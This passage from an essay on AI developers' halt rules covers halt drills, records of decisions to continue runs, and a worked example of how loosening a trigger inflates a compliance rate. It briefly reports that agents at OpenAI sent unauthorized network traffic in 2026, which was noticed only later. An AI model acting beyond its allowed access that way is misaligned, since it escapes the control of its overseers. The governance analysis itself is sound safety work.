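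A useful drill would also cover what happens after the halt begins. *“Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment” is organizationally hard* warns that idle staff demand their managers' attention when the managers need to think about the danger. Employees who don't know the plan may fear for their jobs or leave for a competitor, and managers may avoid preparing for a pause because the conversations are awkward. A developer could decide beforehand what each team would work on during a four-week halt, then test the plan for a day.

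Rehearsing a halt probably helps staff carry it out more than it helps them decide to halt. The pilots who landed from unstable approaches were already confident that they could go around. A drill also can't reproduce the temptation to continue, because everyone knows that work will resume in an hour. Unannounced tests would be somewhat more realistic. For example, an auditor could plant a result that should trigger a halt among a model's real test results, then record whether anyone notices and how long they take to act.

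### Recording every continuation

An AI developer that announces its halts but keeps no record of the times it continued would have the same blind spot as an airline whose software ignores mildly unstable approaches.

Rosenbacke and colleagues want a written record made before a decision takes effect. It would show who supplied the evidence, who objected and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still reverse the decision. The outcome would be added later. Reviewers would judge how people made the decision rather than how it turned out, which suits a setting where most risky choices end well. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) similarly urges auditors to check whether a company looks for weaknesses before they cause an incident, and *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) suggests that regular reporting could bring AI closer to aviation's norms.

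Challenger is a serious counterexample, because NASA's engineers did document the damaged seals, and NASA used each safe return as part of the case for the next launch. According to Barkett and colleagues, this kind of drift happens while people follow the rules, so thorough records can make a bad habit look officially approved. They recommend that developers gather new safety evidence for each generation of models and treat earlier successes as precedent rather than proof. A reviewer from outside the project should also read the decisions to continue together, since a team may have abandoned the rule after five exceptions in a row, even if each was reasonable.

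Records can also make people defensive. If a named manager expects blame for every decision to continue that ends badly, they may avoid writing down doubts or define the trigger so that it rarely applies. Airlines have partly solved this with confidential follow-up, which can hide a pilot's identity among thousands of flights. A developer with six cases a year has too few to hide a manager's identity.

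### A worked example: fifty runs

Suppose a developer carries out 50 training or evaluation runs in a year. Six meet a trigger that requires a halt, and the developer halts one of the six, so its compliance rate is 17 percent. An outsider who hears only about that halt might think the developer is careful. Dividing by all 50 runs would give 2 percent, which measures how often the developer halts rather than how often it follows its rule.

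To calculate the rate, the developer would have to record, for every run:

- the exact wording of the trigger at the time, and the raw test results
- whether anyone carried out the required tests, and when
- when the first sign of trouble appeared, when someone recognized it, and when the run stopped
- who announced the trigger, who decided, and the reason for any exception
- when work resumed, and on what evidence

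Each item can change the answer. If staff never tested four of the other 44 runs, and all four would have met the trigger, the true rate is one in ten. If the rules allowed a written exception in two of the six cases, the rate is one in four. If the stopped run hadn't met the trigger and someone halted it for another reason, the rate is zero out of five. The times matter because a halt can come too late to help. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that OpenAI's engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorized traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its significance until an audit in July.

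Six cases are also too few for a firm conclusion. Even if they were a fair sample of how the developer behaves, its long-run rate of halting could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 percent to over 60 percent. The developer would learn more from closely reading all five cases in which it continued than from the percentage.

Now suppose that the developer loosens the trigger, so that only two of the same six runs meet it, including the one it stopped. In another version, it tightens the trigger and becomes more cautious:

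| | Original trigger | Looser trigger | Stricter trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Runs that meet the trigger | 6 | 2 | 20 |
| Runs stopped | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Compliance rate | 17% | 50% | 15% |

The looser trigger triples the compliance rate, although the developer runs the same models and stops the same one. The rate rises because four runs no longer count, and those runs are still as dangerous as before. With the stricter trigger, the developer stops three times as many runs, but its compliance rate falls slightly.

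A developer that changes its trigger should therefore apply both the old and new triggers to the same runs for a while and publish both rates. It could also report how many decisions changed after someone objected, which Rosenbacke and colleagues consider more informative than the number of stops. Frequent stops may mean that supervisors are alert, or that the project keeps starting runs with problems it should have fixed first.
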